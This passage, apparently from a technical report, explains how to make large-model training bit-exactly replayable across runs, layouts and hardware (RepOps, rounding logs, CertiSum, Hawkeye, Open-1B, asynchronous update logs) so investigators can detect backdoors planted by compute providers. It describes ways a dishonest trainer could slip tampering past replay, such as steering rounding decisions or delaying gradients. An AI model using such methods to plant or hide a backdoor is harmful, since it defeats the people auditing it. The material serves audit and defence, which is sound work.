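The collective that combines the GPUs' totals also has to use the same algorithm in the original run and the replay. In a ring, a running total passes from one device to the next, and each device adds its own numbers. In a tree, devices combine their numbers in pairs. Both are correct, but they group the additions differently. The developer should also record each device's position, since the order would change if two providers swapped places in a ring.

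For some of its gradients, DeepSeek-AI has each device receive the other devices' contributions separately and then add them itself in 32 bits, instead of using a ring or a tree. The company chose this to limit rounding errors, but it would also help an investigator, because the receiving device could hash each contribution before adding it. In a ring, a device receives only the running total. Before sending these gradients, the devices shorten them to BF16 by stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. A replay would need to take those random draws from a recorded seed, like any others.

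### A rounding difference that changes the expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the experts in a layer and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.50001 and 0.50000 for the last place, a rounding difference can reverse their order and send the token through a different set of weights. The outputs may then differ substantially, and so may the gradients, because the backward pass adjusts a different expert.

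Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, measured how far such differences spread in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters. They measured the average gap between the log-probabilities that a training program and a text-generation program gave to the same tokens. Two runs of the same program with the same configuration differed by 95% to 97% of that gap. The researchers then removed every source of variation, changed one number in the model's input for one token by the smallest possible amount, and ran the model again. On the tokens that followed, this run differed from the unchanged one by 69% to 91% of the original gap.

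This means that removing most of the sources of variation may help an investigator very little. It also weakens the case for using the size of a mismatch to separate harmless rounding from tampering, because in a mixture-of-experts model, a provider with a slightly different kernel could return a gradient that looks quite wrong.

Recording the router's choices helps somewhat. Some reinforcement learning systems already save the experts chosen during text generation and make the training program use the same ones. In tests of this method by Zhu and colleagues, two runs of the training program still differed by 52.7% of the gap. A provider could also have tampered with the recorded choices fed into a replay, just as it could with logged gradients. It would be safer to recompute the choices and use the record only to find the first mismatch.

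In the backward pass through the experts, several GPUs send results to the same buffer on another GPU. The position of each result normally depends on when the data arrive, so it varies between runs. To prevent this, DeepSeek-AI works out the order of the tokens beforehand and gives each sender a separate region of memory.

### Repeating a run and changing its layout

A developer can aim for either of two levels of repeatability. The weaker level, repeatability across runs, gives bit-exact results whenever the machines, software, settings and parallelism layout are the same. The stronger level, repeatability across layouts, keeps results bit-exact even when the number of GPUs or the division of work changes.

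The invented case shows the difference. With eight providers, provider 3 adds the gradients of windows 3 and 11, and provider 7 adds those of windows 7 and 15. With four providers, provider 3 handles all four windows. If $g_m$ stands for the gradient of window $m$, these gradients enter the total as

$$(g_3 + g_{11}) \;\text{ and }\; (g_7 + g_{15}) \qquad \text{or as} \qquad ((g_3 + g_7) + g_{11}) + g_{15}.$$

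Each arrangement may repeat perfectly on its own and still disagree with the other.

A replay on fewer machines therefore needs repeatability across layouts, unless the replay program reproduces the original grouping. A single GPU could compute $g_3 + g_{11}$, store the result, compute $g_7 + g_{15}$, and then combine all the totals in the order that the eight providers used. Donaghy and colleagues do this when they use one GPU in place of their 48. This method takes longer and requires the developer to have logged the layout. If the original run also split weight matrices by rows, the replay must also reproduce those partial sums inside every affected layer.

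Software makers use the word "deterministic" for guarantees of different strengths, so the developer has to read the conditions. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, distinguishes bitwise determinism from the less demanding goal of fixing the seeds. NVIDIA's *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* (2026) describes three settings for sums in one of its libraries. The fastest doesn't guarantee repeatable results, the default repeats them on the same GPU, and the strictest gives identical results on different GPUs. On an H200, the strictest setting took 20% to 30% longer for large sums. It applies only to sums within the library, not to the order in which a separate collective combines the GPUs' totals.

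### Settings for Megatron and PyTorch

Megatron is NVIDIA's software for training large language models on many GPUs. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a page of instructions for bit-exact reinforcement learning, gives these settings for the training side:

| Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `--deterministic-mode` | Turns on Megatron's deterministic mode |
| `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` | Makes NVIDIA's communication library use a ring for collectives |
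| `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0` | Forbids nondeterministic algorithms in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library |
| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | Fixes cuBLAS's working memory, which can otherwise affect how it computes a result |

The instructions also call for uninstalling FlashAttention-3. An operator who keeps it must make sure the training program turns on the library's deterministic mode, described above.

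Megatron runs on PyTorch, where the main switch for repeatable arithmetic is `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. According to Yang and colleagues, PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces operations with deterministic versions and stops with an error where none exists. If the program silently continued instead, the developer would be left with a log that can't produce an exact replay. The mode also stops tuning the kernels that compute sums. PyTorch guarantees repeatability only within one release on one platform, so an upgrade in the middle of a run could break it.

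The saved environment should also include the GPU driver. Some kernels are shipped in an intermediate form that the driver compiles to machine code when the program starts, and Yang and colleagues warn that a driver update can then change the results of an unchanged program.

With everything fixed, the developer can run the first few dozen steps twice and compare the hashes of the training state. A mismatch shows that some source of variation remains. A match is less conclusive, because atomic additions might arrive in the same order both times. The test is therefore worth repeating while other jobs compete for the same machines. The developer would repeat the steps with fewer GPUs to find out whether a smaller cluster could replay the run.

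How much these settings slow training depends heavily on the model and on how well engineers have tuned the deterministic kernels. Slow deterministic operations caused most of the delay that Chen and colleagues measured in 2022, but DeepSeek-AI's experience suggests that much of that delay was avoidable. In October 2026, NVIDIA published a method for bit-exact training with Megatron Core, the library at the centre of Megatron. Zhu and colleagues class this method among the systems that make repeated runs of one configuration identical, but not runs with different parallelism layouts.

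### When one program generates and another trains

Reinforcement learning often involves two such programs. A generating engine, such as vLLM, has the model write responses. After something scores them, a training engine, such as Megatron, adjusts the weights to make good responses more likely. Both engines compute the probability of every token the model wrote. With the same weights the two figures should agree, but each engine uses the kernels and layout that suit its own work. For token $t$, the mismatch is

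$$\delta_t = \log p_t^{\text{train}} - \log p_t^{\text{generate}}.$$

The mismatches add up over a response. If $\delta_t$ were $-0.001$ on each of 5,000 tokens, the training engine's probability for the whole response would be $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of the generating engine's. Zhu and colleagues found that $\delta_t$ is negative on average, because the generating engine more often samples tokens to which it assigns a slightly higher probability than the training engine does.

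In their experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B, this mismatch was enough to ruin the model. With ordinary engines, training peaked near step 220, and accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems then fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300. With the same recipe and bit-exact engines, the model reached 36.7%. The researchers ran each version only once, but the mismatch in the failing runs began to rise 12 to 28 steps before the scores fell, which supports their explanation. A set of corrections to the learning algorithm, applied from step 200, also prevented the collapse, although the engines still disagreed. As with the loss spikes described earlier, someone who looked only at the data around step 220 might have blamed a supplier for a problem caused by the arithmetic.

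Reinforcement learning also requires a choice about what to log. If the developer saves every response and its score, a replay of the training doesn't need the generating engine, and repeatability across runs is enough. But the replay then takes the logged responses as inputs, and a dishonest provider could have altered them. If the generating and training engines agree bit for bit, the investigator can check the log more strictly by recomputing each token's probability on the training engine and comparing it with the logged figure. Any difference means that the logged figure did not come from the declared weights and arithmetic. A match doesn't prove the log is honest, since a provider could insert an unlikely token and report its true probability. To rule that out, the investigator needs the random seed that selected the tokens.

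Zhang and colleagues make the engines agree by fixing a single order of addition. Their Tree-Based Invariant Kernels add eight pieces of a sum, for example, as

$$((a+b)+(c+d)) + ((e+f)+(g+h)).$$

One GPU can compute the whole tree. Two GPUs can compute half each, or four can compute one pair each, and then combine their results along the remaining branches. The grouping is the same in all three cases. In tests with Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, the researchers ran each prompt under twelve combinations of batch size and GPU count. Ordinary arithmetic produced twelve different responses per prompt. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to 7.87 on average, and adding the fixed tree reduced it to one.

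On four H20 GPUs, the combination made text generation 22% to 63% slower, although Zhang and colleagues describe their kernels as a demonstration and say they haven't fully optimised them. Other systems that impose a common order are much slower. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, one that gives up tensor, context and expert parallelism during generation took 7 to 11 times as long per training step.

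Zhu and colleagues' own system, UniMatch, makes the order irrelevant instead. Where it can, it divides matrices by columns so that no GPU holds a partial sum. Elsewhere it converts numbers to integers before combining them:

$$S = s \sum_i \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{x_i}{s}\right).$$

Every GPU uses the same scale $s$, so although each number may lose a little precision in the conversion, it loses the same amount in every layout. Integer addition doesn't round, so with 64-bit integers, $(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}$ is 1 in any order. It is hard to choose $s$ before all the numbers exist, because too small a scale could make the sum overflow and too large a scale would round small numbers to zero. For attention, UniMatch bases the scale on the block of text that contains the current token, so every layout can compute the scale in the same way.

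Over 300 training steps, vLLM and Megatron agreed exactly on all 16.6 billion response tokens, despite using different layouts. The ordinary engines disagreed on 88.2% of tokens. Each step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the ordinary engines on the two models tested, and the training engine's peak memory use rose by 21% to 34%.

UniMatch guarantees agreement only in the forward pass, because both engines compute probabilities there. It keeps FlashAttention-3's backward kernel, so the attention gradients still depend on how the GPUs divide a long sequence. An investigator who replayed training on fewer machines could match every token's probability at the first step and still end that step with different weights.

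## Replaying the run on different hardware

A deterministic run repeats bit-exactly on the same machines, but an outside investigator rarely has access to them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) suggests that the investigator might be a non-profit organisation with modest computing resources, or a rival company with different GPUs. In the invented case, the eight compute providers own the original machines, so borrowing them would mean relying on the suspects. Some providers may also have replaced their GPUs before anyone noticed the backdoor.

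The investigator therefore needs the run to be hardware-independent, meaning bit-exact across different kinds of processor. Deterministic settings don't guarantee this. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeat runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but the weights from different types grew further apart as training went on.

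### Why processors disagree

GPUs with different numbers of cores divide long sums differently, which changes the order of addition. But two processors can produce different results even if they add in the same order.

One reason is the fused multiply-add, which computes $a \times b + c$ and rounds once instead of twice. Take $a = b = 1 + 2^{-12}$ and $c = -(1 + 2^{-11})$ in 32-bit arithmetic. The exact product is $1 + 2^{-11} + 2^{-24}$, which is one binary digit too long to store. Rounding the product before adding $c$ drops the last term and gives 0, while the fused operation gives $2^{-24}$. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, determines which version is used, and this varies between compilers for different processors.

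Processors also treat very small numbers differently. Below $2^{-126}$, or about $10^{-38}$, the 32-bit format represents numbers with fewer significant digits. Calculating with these subnormal numbers is slow. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and CPUs keep them by default, according to Donaghy and colleagues. They also found that CPUs round the true quotient when dividing, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal, so the last digit can differ unless the divisor is a power of two.

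The hardest differences to remove are inside the GPU's matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. A matrix unit typically aligns several products by size and adds them in one step, using an adder of limited width that cuts off the lowest digits. The manufacturer decides how many products to add at once, how many digits to keep and how to round the result. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) tested three generations of NVIDIA's tensor cores and found that they follow none of the rounding rules in IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) had to describe the tensor cores of eleven GPUs one by one, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) reports that AMD's units differ significantly from NVIDIA's.

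Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with four products:

$$65504 \times 1 \;+\; 1 \times 0.001 \;-\; 65504 \times 1 \;+\; 1 \times 0.001.$$

The answer should be 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returned 0.0020, but its L40S returned 0. The disagreement is puzzling, because the researchers' own tests found that the two generations' tensor cores have the same structure. The example still shows that a small term can be lost when added to a large one. A programmer can't prevent this by choosing the order of addition, because the hardware fixes the order inside the matrix unit.

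### Using one order of addition everywhere

Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of GPUs with many owners, wrote a library called RepOps to make different processors agree. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe the first version. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik} B_{kj}.$$

RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries at the same time, in any order. Within each entry, it adds the products in order from $k=1$ to $K$, so every GPU rounds at the same points. The library also includes its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine, which different processors would otherwise compute slightly differently.

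This is simple but leaves parts of the GPU idle, especially when the matrices are small. Multiplying large matrices took about 35% longer than with PyTorch's usual software on an NVIDIA T4 and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. Multiplying matrices 256 numbers wide took about three times as long. The slowdown in training a whole model varied even more. A Llama model with a billion parameters took 67% longer to train on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4.

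The first version worked only on one GPU at a time and with 32-bit numbers. It assumed that the hardware follows the IEEE standard, but fewer GPUs do so in the shorter number formats common in training. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to fixing the order of operations, since the same order can still give different answers if two manufacturers' GPUs round the intermediate results differently.

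Donaghy and colleagues, who also work at Gensyn, have since extended RepOps to ordinary processors, Apple's GPUs and training on many GPUs. Where processors differ, RepOps makes them all behave like the least capable one. Because Apple's GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, RepOps does so on every processor. It also never uses the fused multiply-add.

Donaghy and colleagues avoid most of the tensor cores' odd rounding by using 8-bit integers for the largest matrix multiplications, so the tensor cores add the products as 32-bit integers, without rounding. The developer can't use integers for everything. Xia and colleagues tried integer arithmetic to match results between processors and GPUs, but some numbers in the transformer were too large for the format or spanned too wide a range. They went back to deterministic floating-point arithmetic and showed exact replay only on matching machines.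 Donaghy and colleagues keep floating-point numbers for the loss, the optimizer and several other parts of the model, where RepOps has to fix the order of operations.

### Logging the trainer's rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues instead let each GPU add numbers in its own order. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and then rounds the output to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the last few digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding should remove them.

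Rounding sometimes fails to make the two GPUs' results match, because two nearly equal numbers can lie on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose for simplicity that the program rounds to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 and the investigator's computes 2.5001, the trainer gets 2 and the investigator would get 3. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the investigator follows the log and also gets 2.

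However, the investigator can't copy every rounding decision. If the trainer computes 2.0001 and the investigator computes 1.9999, both round to 2, but the trainer rounds down and the investigator rounds up. Copying "down" would give the investigator 1. To avoid this, the trainer logs a direction only if the number is far enough from its rounded value, and otherwise logs "ignore". Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte, because $3^5 = 243$ is less than 256.

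The researchers tested the method on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained a 23-million-parameter image classifier, ResNet-50, from scratch and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter language model, GPT-2, on Shakespeare. For every pairing of the trainer's GPU with the investigator's, the replay produced weights identical to those from the original run. With the method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the replay took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

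The main drawback is the size of the logs. After compression, each training step added 96 MB for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2, although the investigator needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, fewer than one in ten million of the logged decisions. At GPT-2's rate, 20,000 steps of 512 tokens each would need 400 GB. If each microbatch in the invented case is one window of text, a step has about 65,000 tokens, so the log would exceed 50 TB even if the model were no larger than GPT-2. The researchers also didn't test training on several GPUs at once.

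Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences will stay in the extra digits. They also point out that the method needs more precision than the trained model uses, while developers increasingly train at lower precision to save time and memory.

A rounding log also gives a dishonest trainer another input to manipulate. If $n$ rounding decisions are close enough to a boundary to go either way, the trainer can choose among up to $2^n$ models, all of which would pass the replay. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little control to insert a chosen backdoor, since all of those models come from the correct data and settings. That seems right for a few tiny changes, but they leave a full analysis to later work. An investigator could reduce the risk by accepting a logged direction only where their own result is also close to the boundary.

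### Checking that a sum never rounded

CertiSum, published by Rhyner and colleagues in November 2026, checks whether a low-precision sum was exact, instead of fixing the order of the additions or logging how they were rounded. If no addition rounded, the sum is the same in any order and on any manufacturer's hardware.

The method uses MXFP4, a format that stores numbers in blocks of 32. Within a block, each number is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, multiplied by a power of two that the whole block shares. Because every scale is a power of two, the program can find a unit small enough to make all the numbers whole. A sum of products then becomes

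$$s = \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k b_k,$$

where $\lambda$ is the unit and every $a_k$ and $b_k$ is an integer.

GPUs usually add these products in 32-bit floating point. Given that format's limit of $2^{24}$ for whole numbers, the sum is exact in any order if

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |a_k b_k| < 2^{24},$$

provided that the unit is also within the format's range. The condition uses absolute values because large positive and negative products can cancel in the final answer after an earlier partial sum has already rounded.

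Calculating $T$ for every output would take as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum starts with a cheaper upper limit:

$$T \le \Big(\sum_k |a_k|\Big) \times \max_k |b_k|.$$

Suppose the magnitudes in one row add up to 20,000 and the largest number in the other is 500. Then $T$ is at most 10 million, below the limit of about 16.8 million, so the GPU's ordinary answer must be exact. The program collects the totals and maximums while it converts the numbers to MXFP4, so checking an output takes the same time however long the sum is. If this test fails, CertiSum tries tighter limits, and if those fail too, it recomputes the sum exactly, using shorter pieces, 64-bit numbers or large integers.

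CertiSum also has to handle sums split across several GPUs. Each GPU keeps its part unrounded until the GPUs have combined all the parts. A number's position in the whole matrix determines its block of 32, so using more or fewer GPUs doesn't change its scale.

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with about eight billion parameters, for 200 steps on AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. They used two datasets, and ran on one GPU and then four on each platform. The losses and the fingerprints of the training state matched at every step, as did the final weights and optimizer values. With the manufacturers' ordinary MXFP4 software, the losses differed from the first step onward. On web text, the typical difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13%.

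In another test, on AMD GPUs only, the researchers changed the number of GPUs or the parallelism layout every 40 steps, and the run still matched one that stayed on a single GPU. This is promising for an investigator with fewer machines, but they didn't combine this test with the comparison between AMD and NVIDIA, where the four GPUs divided the work without splitting any sum.

CertiSum made training steps 11.8% to 60.5% longer with larger inputs, and 15.4% to 77.3% longer with smaller ones, than the same software without the exactness guarantee. The researchers measured this only on AMD GPUs. Four-bit arithmetic is fast enough that CertiSum still matched or beat ordinary BF16 training with the larger inputs, running up to 1.24 times as fast.

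The time each training step takes depends on how often the quick tests are enough. On web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results met the condition for an exact sum. But CertiSum skips the tests for attention and most weight gradients, which make up 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic, and computes these exactly from the start. Training on source code instead of web text lengthened the steps by 16% to 22%.

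CertiSum looks like the best option for a developer who already plans to train in MXFP4, but the evidence covers only 200 steps and at most four GPUs. CertiSum also requires the matrix unit to keep at least 24 significant digits during each addition, which someone has to check for every new chip. Functions such as exponentials and logarithms still have to be made to match separately, which Rhyner and colleagues do with shared tables and fixed rounding rules.

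### Imitating the original GPU

RepOps, rounding logs and CertiSum all have to be part of the original run. If the developer didn't plan for a replay on other hardware, the investigator can try to imitate the original GPU instead.

Badash and colleagues do this for matrix multiplication by feeding NVIDIA's tensor cores numbers chosen to reveal how the cores add. For example, to find out which products the hardware adds first, they give one group of products very large values that cancel out and make all the others tiny. If the result includes the tiny values, the hardware must have added the large group separately before adding the rest. Other tests reveal the internal precision, the rounding and the treatment of subnormal numbers.

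They then wrote a program, Hawkeye, that reproduces the results on an ordinary processor. Its output matched the GPU's for every multiplication they tested, including matrices 4,096 numbers wide, on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. The investigator needs to know which GPU the trainer used, but the trainer doesn't have to change or slow down the original run.

Hawkeye would be most useful for checking a few suspicious calculations from a run that already has a good log. It can't yet replay a whole training run, because an investigator would also have to reproduce the other operations and the way the original software divided each multiplication and combined the results across GPUs. An ordinary processor is also far slower than a GPU at this work.

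### The Open-1B run

Open-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues released in September 2026, is the largest test so far of training for replay on other hardware. They trained it on 400 billion tokens, using six machines with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. The run took 80,957 steps, with 27.8 days of training spread over 29.5 days. They released a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for each step, the training data and the code. Their audit program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's chips, and x86 and ARM CPUs.

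To measure the cost, they compared RepOps with a well-optimised PyTorch version of the same model, which used BF16 and made no attempt to be hardware-independent:

| Machines, with 8 GPUs each | PyTorch, tokens per second | Open-1B, tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

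The gap narrows with more machines mainly because the slow network between them held PyTorch back more. On a faster network, the slowdown with six machines would probably be closer to that with one.

These speeds also leave out hashing, which added about six seconds to every step, or 21% of the total time on six machines. With hashing on, Open-1B processed 169,400 tokens per second, while PyTorch processed 6.7 times as many. Much of this extra hashing time looks avoidable, because the program copied the training state to the CPU to hash it. The team plans to hash it on the GPU instead.

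The run would have been even slower without 8-bit integers. On one machine, the BF16 version of RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch. But the integers also affected the model, and by the end of training its loss had drifted about 0.2 from the PyTorch version's. The slow software limited how much training the team could do. They trained Open-1B on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and its average benchmark score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

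A repeatable calculation can still be wrong. In an earlier attempt at the run, the 8-bit code for attention's backward pass gave the queries a gradient of zero, and other weights grew steadily to compensate. The team fixed this before the final run; otherwise, every auditor would have reproduced the same mistake bit for bit.

### Replaying 48 GPUs on one device

In the main phase of the run, each GPU processed six microbatches per step. To repeat a step on one device, the audit program loads the training state and takes the place of each GPU in turn:

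1. It computes the gradients of GPU 0's six microbatches one at a time. It multiplies each by 1/6 and adds them in order, which gives GPU 0's gradient, $g_0$.
2. It does the same for the machine's other seven GPUs, adding each gradient to a running total, and then takes the average:

$$G_0 = \tfrac{1}{8}\big((((g_0 + g_1) + g_2) + \cdots) + g_7\big).$$

3. It repeats this for the other five machines to get $G_1$ to $G_5$.
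4. It combines the six averages in pairs:

$$g = \tfrac{1}{6}\Big(\big((G_0 + G_1) + (G_2 + G_3)\big) + (G_4 + G_5)\Big).$$

5. It gives $g$ to the optimizer, updates the weights, and compares the hash of the new training state with the published one.

The parentheses follow the order in which the cluster added the gradients. With NVIDIA's usual collective, that order depends on the number and arrangement of the GPUs. When the team tried to reproduce it on one device, the result agreed to about one part in 100 billion but was not bit-exact. They therefore wrote a collective in which each GPU itself adds the contributions to its share of the gradient, as in DeepSeek-AI's. The team's version adds them in numerical order.

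The cluster adds totals between machines in pairs. Machine 0 exchanges totals with machine 1 while machine 2 exchanges with machine 3, and then the two pairs exchange their results. With six machines, machines 4 and 5 are left over and need extra steps. In a test with 804 MB of data, combining the totals from six machines took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for NVIDIA's collective.

Adding in pairs also saves memory during the replay. As soon as $G_1$ is ready, the program can add it to $G_0$ and discard both, so it never needs to keep all six averages. It moves any total that can't be paired yet to disk and keeps only the two it is adding in memory. The cluster and the replay both compute averages by multiplying by the same stored value of 1/6 or 1/8, which avoids the mismatch in division.

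The replay is slow because one device has to do the work of 48. At the speed in the table, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a step that took the cluster 28 seconds, and about 2.4 years for the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. A volunteer who chose step 1,050 would have to start from the checkpoint at step 1,000 and recompute the steps in between. The run contains about 810 stretches between checkpoints, each of which would take an H100 roughly a day and a home computer longer.

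### What an audit of Open-1B could prove

If every step matches, the auditors can rule out secretly added training examples, because those would have changed the gradients and therefore the hashes. This matters because even a few examples can be enough to create a backdoor, as Donaghy and colleagues point out.

Checking only some of the steps gives much weaker evidence. If someone had tampered with one of the 810 stretches and volunteers checked a random tenth of them, the volunteers would miss the tampering 90% of the time. The auditors also have to trust the program that does the checking. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, so an audit that relies on it uses Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's model. An audit that used a separate implementation of the same arithmetic would be more convincing.

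As with any exact replay, even a complete audit would not show that the published data are safe. The auditors would know which documents the model learned from, but they would still have to find the harmful ones and work out their effect on the model. Open-1B's training mix contains 332 million documents from four public collections, and two-thirds of its tokens come from one collection of web pages. The team relied mostly on filtering by the collections' creators. Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an audit would let people be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

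No completed outside audit of Open-1B appears to have been published by early December 2026. The team ran the training in seven segments, restarting from saved checkpoints, and used the hashes to check the steps they repeated. These checks are part of the team's own evidence, and they support the claim that the run was repeatable on the original cluster. They don't test a replay on other hardware, and Rhyner and colleagues note that the team reports no replay on a different number of devices. Checking whether even one 100-step stretch matches on an Apple computer outside Gensyn would be a much better test.

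## Recording the order of updates in asynchronous training

The replays described so far are of synchronous runs, in which all the devices start each step from the same weights and wait for the collective operation to combine their gradients, so one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. In asynchronous training, each worker reads the current weights from a server, computes a gradient and sends it back without waiting for the other workers. The server applies each gradient when it arrives. If other workers' updates have changed the weights in the meantime, the update is stale. *Making Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent Work for Transformers* (Aji and Heafield, 2019) defines staleness as the number of updates that occur between a worker's reading the weights and sending its gradient.

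This means that network delays and machine speeds affect the finished model, so the recorder has to log their effects too.

### Two workers and one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and the loss is $w^2/2$, so the gradient is simply $w$. The weight starts at 1, the step size is 0.5, and two workers send one update each. If both read the weight before either update arrives, both send a gradient of 1:

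$$1 - 0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.$$

If the second worker reads the weight after the server has applied the first update, it reads 0.5 and sends 0.5:

$$1 - 0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

Neither run involves rounding, random numbers or tampering. Both runs would have the same basic log of examples, seeds and learning rates, and deterministic arithmetic would repeat whichever run the timing happened to produce.

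In real training, staleness can seriously harm the model. Aji and Heafield trained a translation model asynchronously on four GPUs, with an average staleness of 3. It scored 30.72 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 35.66 for synchronous training. At higher learning rates, the asynchronous model often scored zero. When the server added up four gradients before each update, the score recovered to 35.84. But the order in which gradients arrive then determines which ones the server adds together.

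### What the log has to hold

With the simplest optimizer, update number $i$ changes the weights as follows:

$$w_{i+1} = w_i - \eta\, a_i\, \nabla L(w_{v_i};\, b_i).$$

Here $b_i$ is the microbatch, $v_i$ is the version of the weights that the worker read, and $a_i$ is the importance the server gave the update, which is 0 if the server dropped it. In the two-worker example, the second worker read version 0 in one run and version 1 in the other. For each gradient, then, the log needs:

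- the worker and the microbatch;
- the version of the weights that the worker read;
- the gradient's place in the order of updates;
- whether the server dropped or reweighted it, and by how much.

Reweighting can also depend on timing. In *Staleness-aware Async-SGD for Distributed Deep Learning* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2015), the server divides the learning rate by the gradient's staleness. A gradient four updates old then counts for a quarter as much as one that is one update old. A provider with a slow connection would have less influence on the model, whatever data it processed.

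These entries take up little space. If each of the eight providers in the invented case sends one gradient per step, the run has 160,000 gradients. At 16 bytes each, their entries take up about 2.6 MB. The replay needs more memory because it has to keep every version of the weights that a worker might still be using. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues found that when the server applied every gradient on arrival, average staleness was about equal to the number of workers, and staleness almost never exceeded twice that number. With eight providers, the replay might have to keep 17 versions, or 68 GB.

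### When the order matters even if the gradients stay the same

In the two-worker example, timing matters only because it changes what the second worker reads. Once the gradients are fixed, the server can subtract them in either order and get the same result, apart from rounding. This stops being true with momentum, where the optimizer keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients. Take the rule

$$m \leftarrow 0.5\,m + g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - 0.5\,m,$$

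starting from $w = 1$ and $m = 0$, and suppose the two gradients are 1 and −1:

| Order of arrival | After the first update | After the second update |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then −1 | $m = 1$, $w = 0.5$ | $m = -0.5$, $w = 0.75$ |
| −1, then 1 | $m = -1$, $w = 1.5$ | $m = 0.5$, $w = 1.25$ |

Without momentum, the weight would return to 1 in both cases.

Clipping, which limits the size of a gradient, can also make the order matter, though not if the server clips each gradient separately. Suppose the server adds gradients in pairs and limits each sum to between −1 and 1. If the gradients arrive in the order 2, −2, 1, 1, the sums are 0 and 2. The server clips the 2 to 1, so the total is 1. If they arrive in the order 2, 1, −2, 1, the sums are 3 and −1. The server clips the 3 to 1, so the total is 0.

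The Adam optimizer is also sensitive to how gradients are grouped because it adjusts for their typical size. Aji and Heafield point out that, at the start of training, two separate gradients of 0.5 move a weight twice as far as a single gradient of 1.

A dishonest provider could change the model just by delaying an honest gradient. A replay with the logged order would reproduce the change and match the original run exactly. The log would show that the gradient was late, but not whether the provider had delayed it on purpose.

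### Training without locks

A server that applies updates one at a time gives each version of the weights a clear number. Lock-free training, which Aji and Heafield trace to work by Recht and colleagues in 2011, has no such versions because the workers write to the same memory without waiting for one another. In the two-worker example, both workers could read 1, calculate 0.5 and write it back. One update would overwrite the other, leaving the weight at 0.5, a third possible result.

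Atomic additions would prevent the lost update, but a worker could still read some weights before another worker's update and the rest after it. No single version number can describe that mixture, so an exact replay would need the version of every weight at every read. At four bytes per weight, a model with a billion weights would need 4 GB per read. Storing the gradients instead would take the same space, but the replay would then accept a doctored gradient as an input.

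Recording would also slow the workers and so change the timing it was meant to capture. A developer who may later need to trace a behaviour should avoid lock-free training, or at least divide the weights into blocks and lock one block at a time. The developer then has to log only one version number per block.

### Machines that join and leave

When machines leave a synchronous run and the rest still work in step, the developer needs to log only the new parallelism layout. Training over long distances is harder because waiting for every gradient would take too long. In DiLoCo, a method for slow connections, each cluster of machines (a "learner") trains alone for many steps. The learners then send their weight changes, and a second optimizer treats the average change as a gradient.

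*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, also lets learners train without waiting for one another. It divides the model into 24 fragments, and a central server merges one fragment at each step. The server waits for a minimum number of learners, allows a short grace period, and then merges without the rest. The team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the United States, at about the same speed as in a single location. Ordinary data-parallel training over the same connections was at least ten times slower, although the team had not reserved extra bandwidth for it.

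The server gives each learner's contribution the weight

$$\text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}},$$

counted since the learner last received that fragment. If a learner loses half its chips and processes half as many tokens in the same number of steps, its weight falls to a quarter. Since each learner trains on its own share of the data, a hardware failure can make one supplier's examples count for less.

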